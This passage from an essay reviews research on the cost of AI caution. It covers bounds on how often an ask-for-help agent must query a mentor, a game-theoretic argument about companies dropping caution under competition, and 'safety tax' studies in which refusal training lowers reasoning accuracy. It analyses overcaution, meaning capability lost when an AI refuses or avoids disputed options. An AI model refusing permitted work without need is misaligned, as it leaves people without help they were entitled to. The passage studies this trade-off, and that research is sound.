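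Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in the worst case, an agent that can ask a mentor for help either keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Asking can become rarer if the mentor's way of acting is learnable in a standard technical sense and advice about one situation remains nearly as good in similar ones.

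Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to an agent that must also earn a high reward. Its average shortfall relative to the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks for help both shrink toward zero. But their bound on the number of questions over *T* decisions grows in proportion to *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), where *n* is the number of dimensions in which situations can vary. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million decisions is as follows.

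| Dimensions | Share of decisions on which the AI asks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

Even 3% is about 32,000 questions, which would take a person 13 working weeks to answer at a minute each. These are upper limits, and an AI that recognized similar situations well might ask far fewer. It would still have to ask most often about unfamiliar situations, where the mentor's answers may be least settled.

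### When others are less careful

People who use a cautious AI lose the benefits of the options it refuses, while the harm from less cautious systems may fall on everyone. Suppose ten companies can each gain 1 by dropping caution, and each one that does causes harm of 3, spread evenly over all ten. Dropping caution gains a company 1 and adds 0.3 to the harm it suffers, so it comes out 0.7 ahead whatever the others do. But if all ten drop it, each gains 1 and suffers 3, which leaves each of them 2 worse off than if they had all stayed cautious.

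A company that would gain less than 0.3 by dropping caution would have no reason to drop it, even without an agreement. Reducing the capability lost to caution can therefore change what companies do, as well as help those that are already careful. Carroll and colleagues expect strong economic incentives that often conflict with users' well-being. Steiner suspects that even a good imitation of human reasoning can't avoid a trade-off between staying competitive and staying human-like.

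Competition also makes caution less protective. If other AI systems push the world into states where models of people disagree, one careful AI can't keep people out of those states by refusing to help. It may then have to act where the models disagree about every option, and if it followed a unanimity rule, it would end up accepting whatever default the other systems had set.

Most recent measurements of the capability lost to safety concern a different kind of caution. *Safety Tax* (2025) examined reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Training them to handle harmful requests safely made them less accurate on three reasoning benchmarks. Training on direct refusals made the models safer than training on SafeChain, another set of safety examples, but it also reduced their accuracy more. The paper concludes that this trade-off seems unavoidable, at least when developers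 train for reasoning first and safety second.

Later work tries to reduce this safety tax, which *SAVeR²* (2026) defines as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training. *SAVeR²* proposes training on moderately difficult examples with rewards that a program can check. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews other approaches, including shorter safety reasoning and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

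Acceptable models of a person would mostly agree that an AI should refuse the harmful requests in these tests. The results therefore show how much capability an AI loses when it is trained to refuse, but not what people lose when it avoids disputed options. The early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues is closer to avoiding disputed options, because it gives up further gains as soon as the reward would fall under any plausible reward function, but they measured the loss only in small simulated worlds with a known true reward. A more direct test would give the same AI increasingly unfamiliar tasks, with and without a ban on disputed options, and score the results under each acceptable model.
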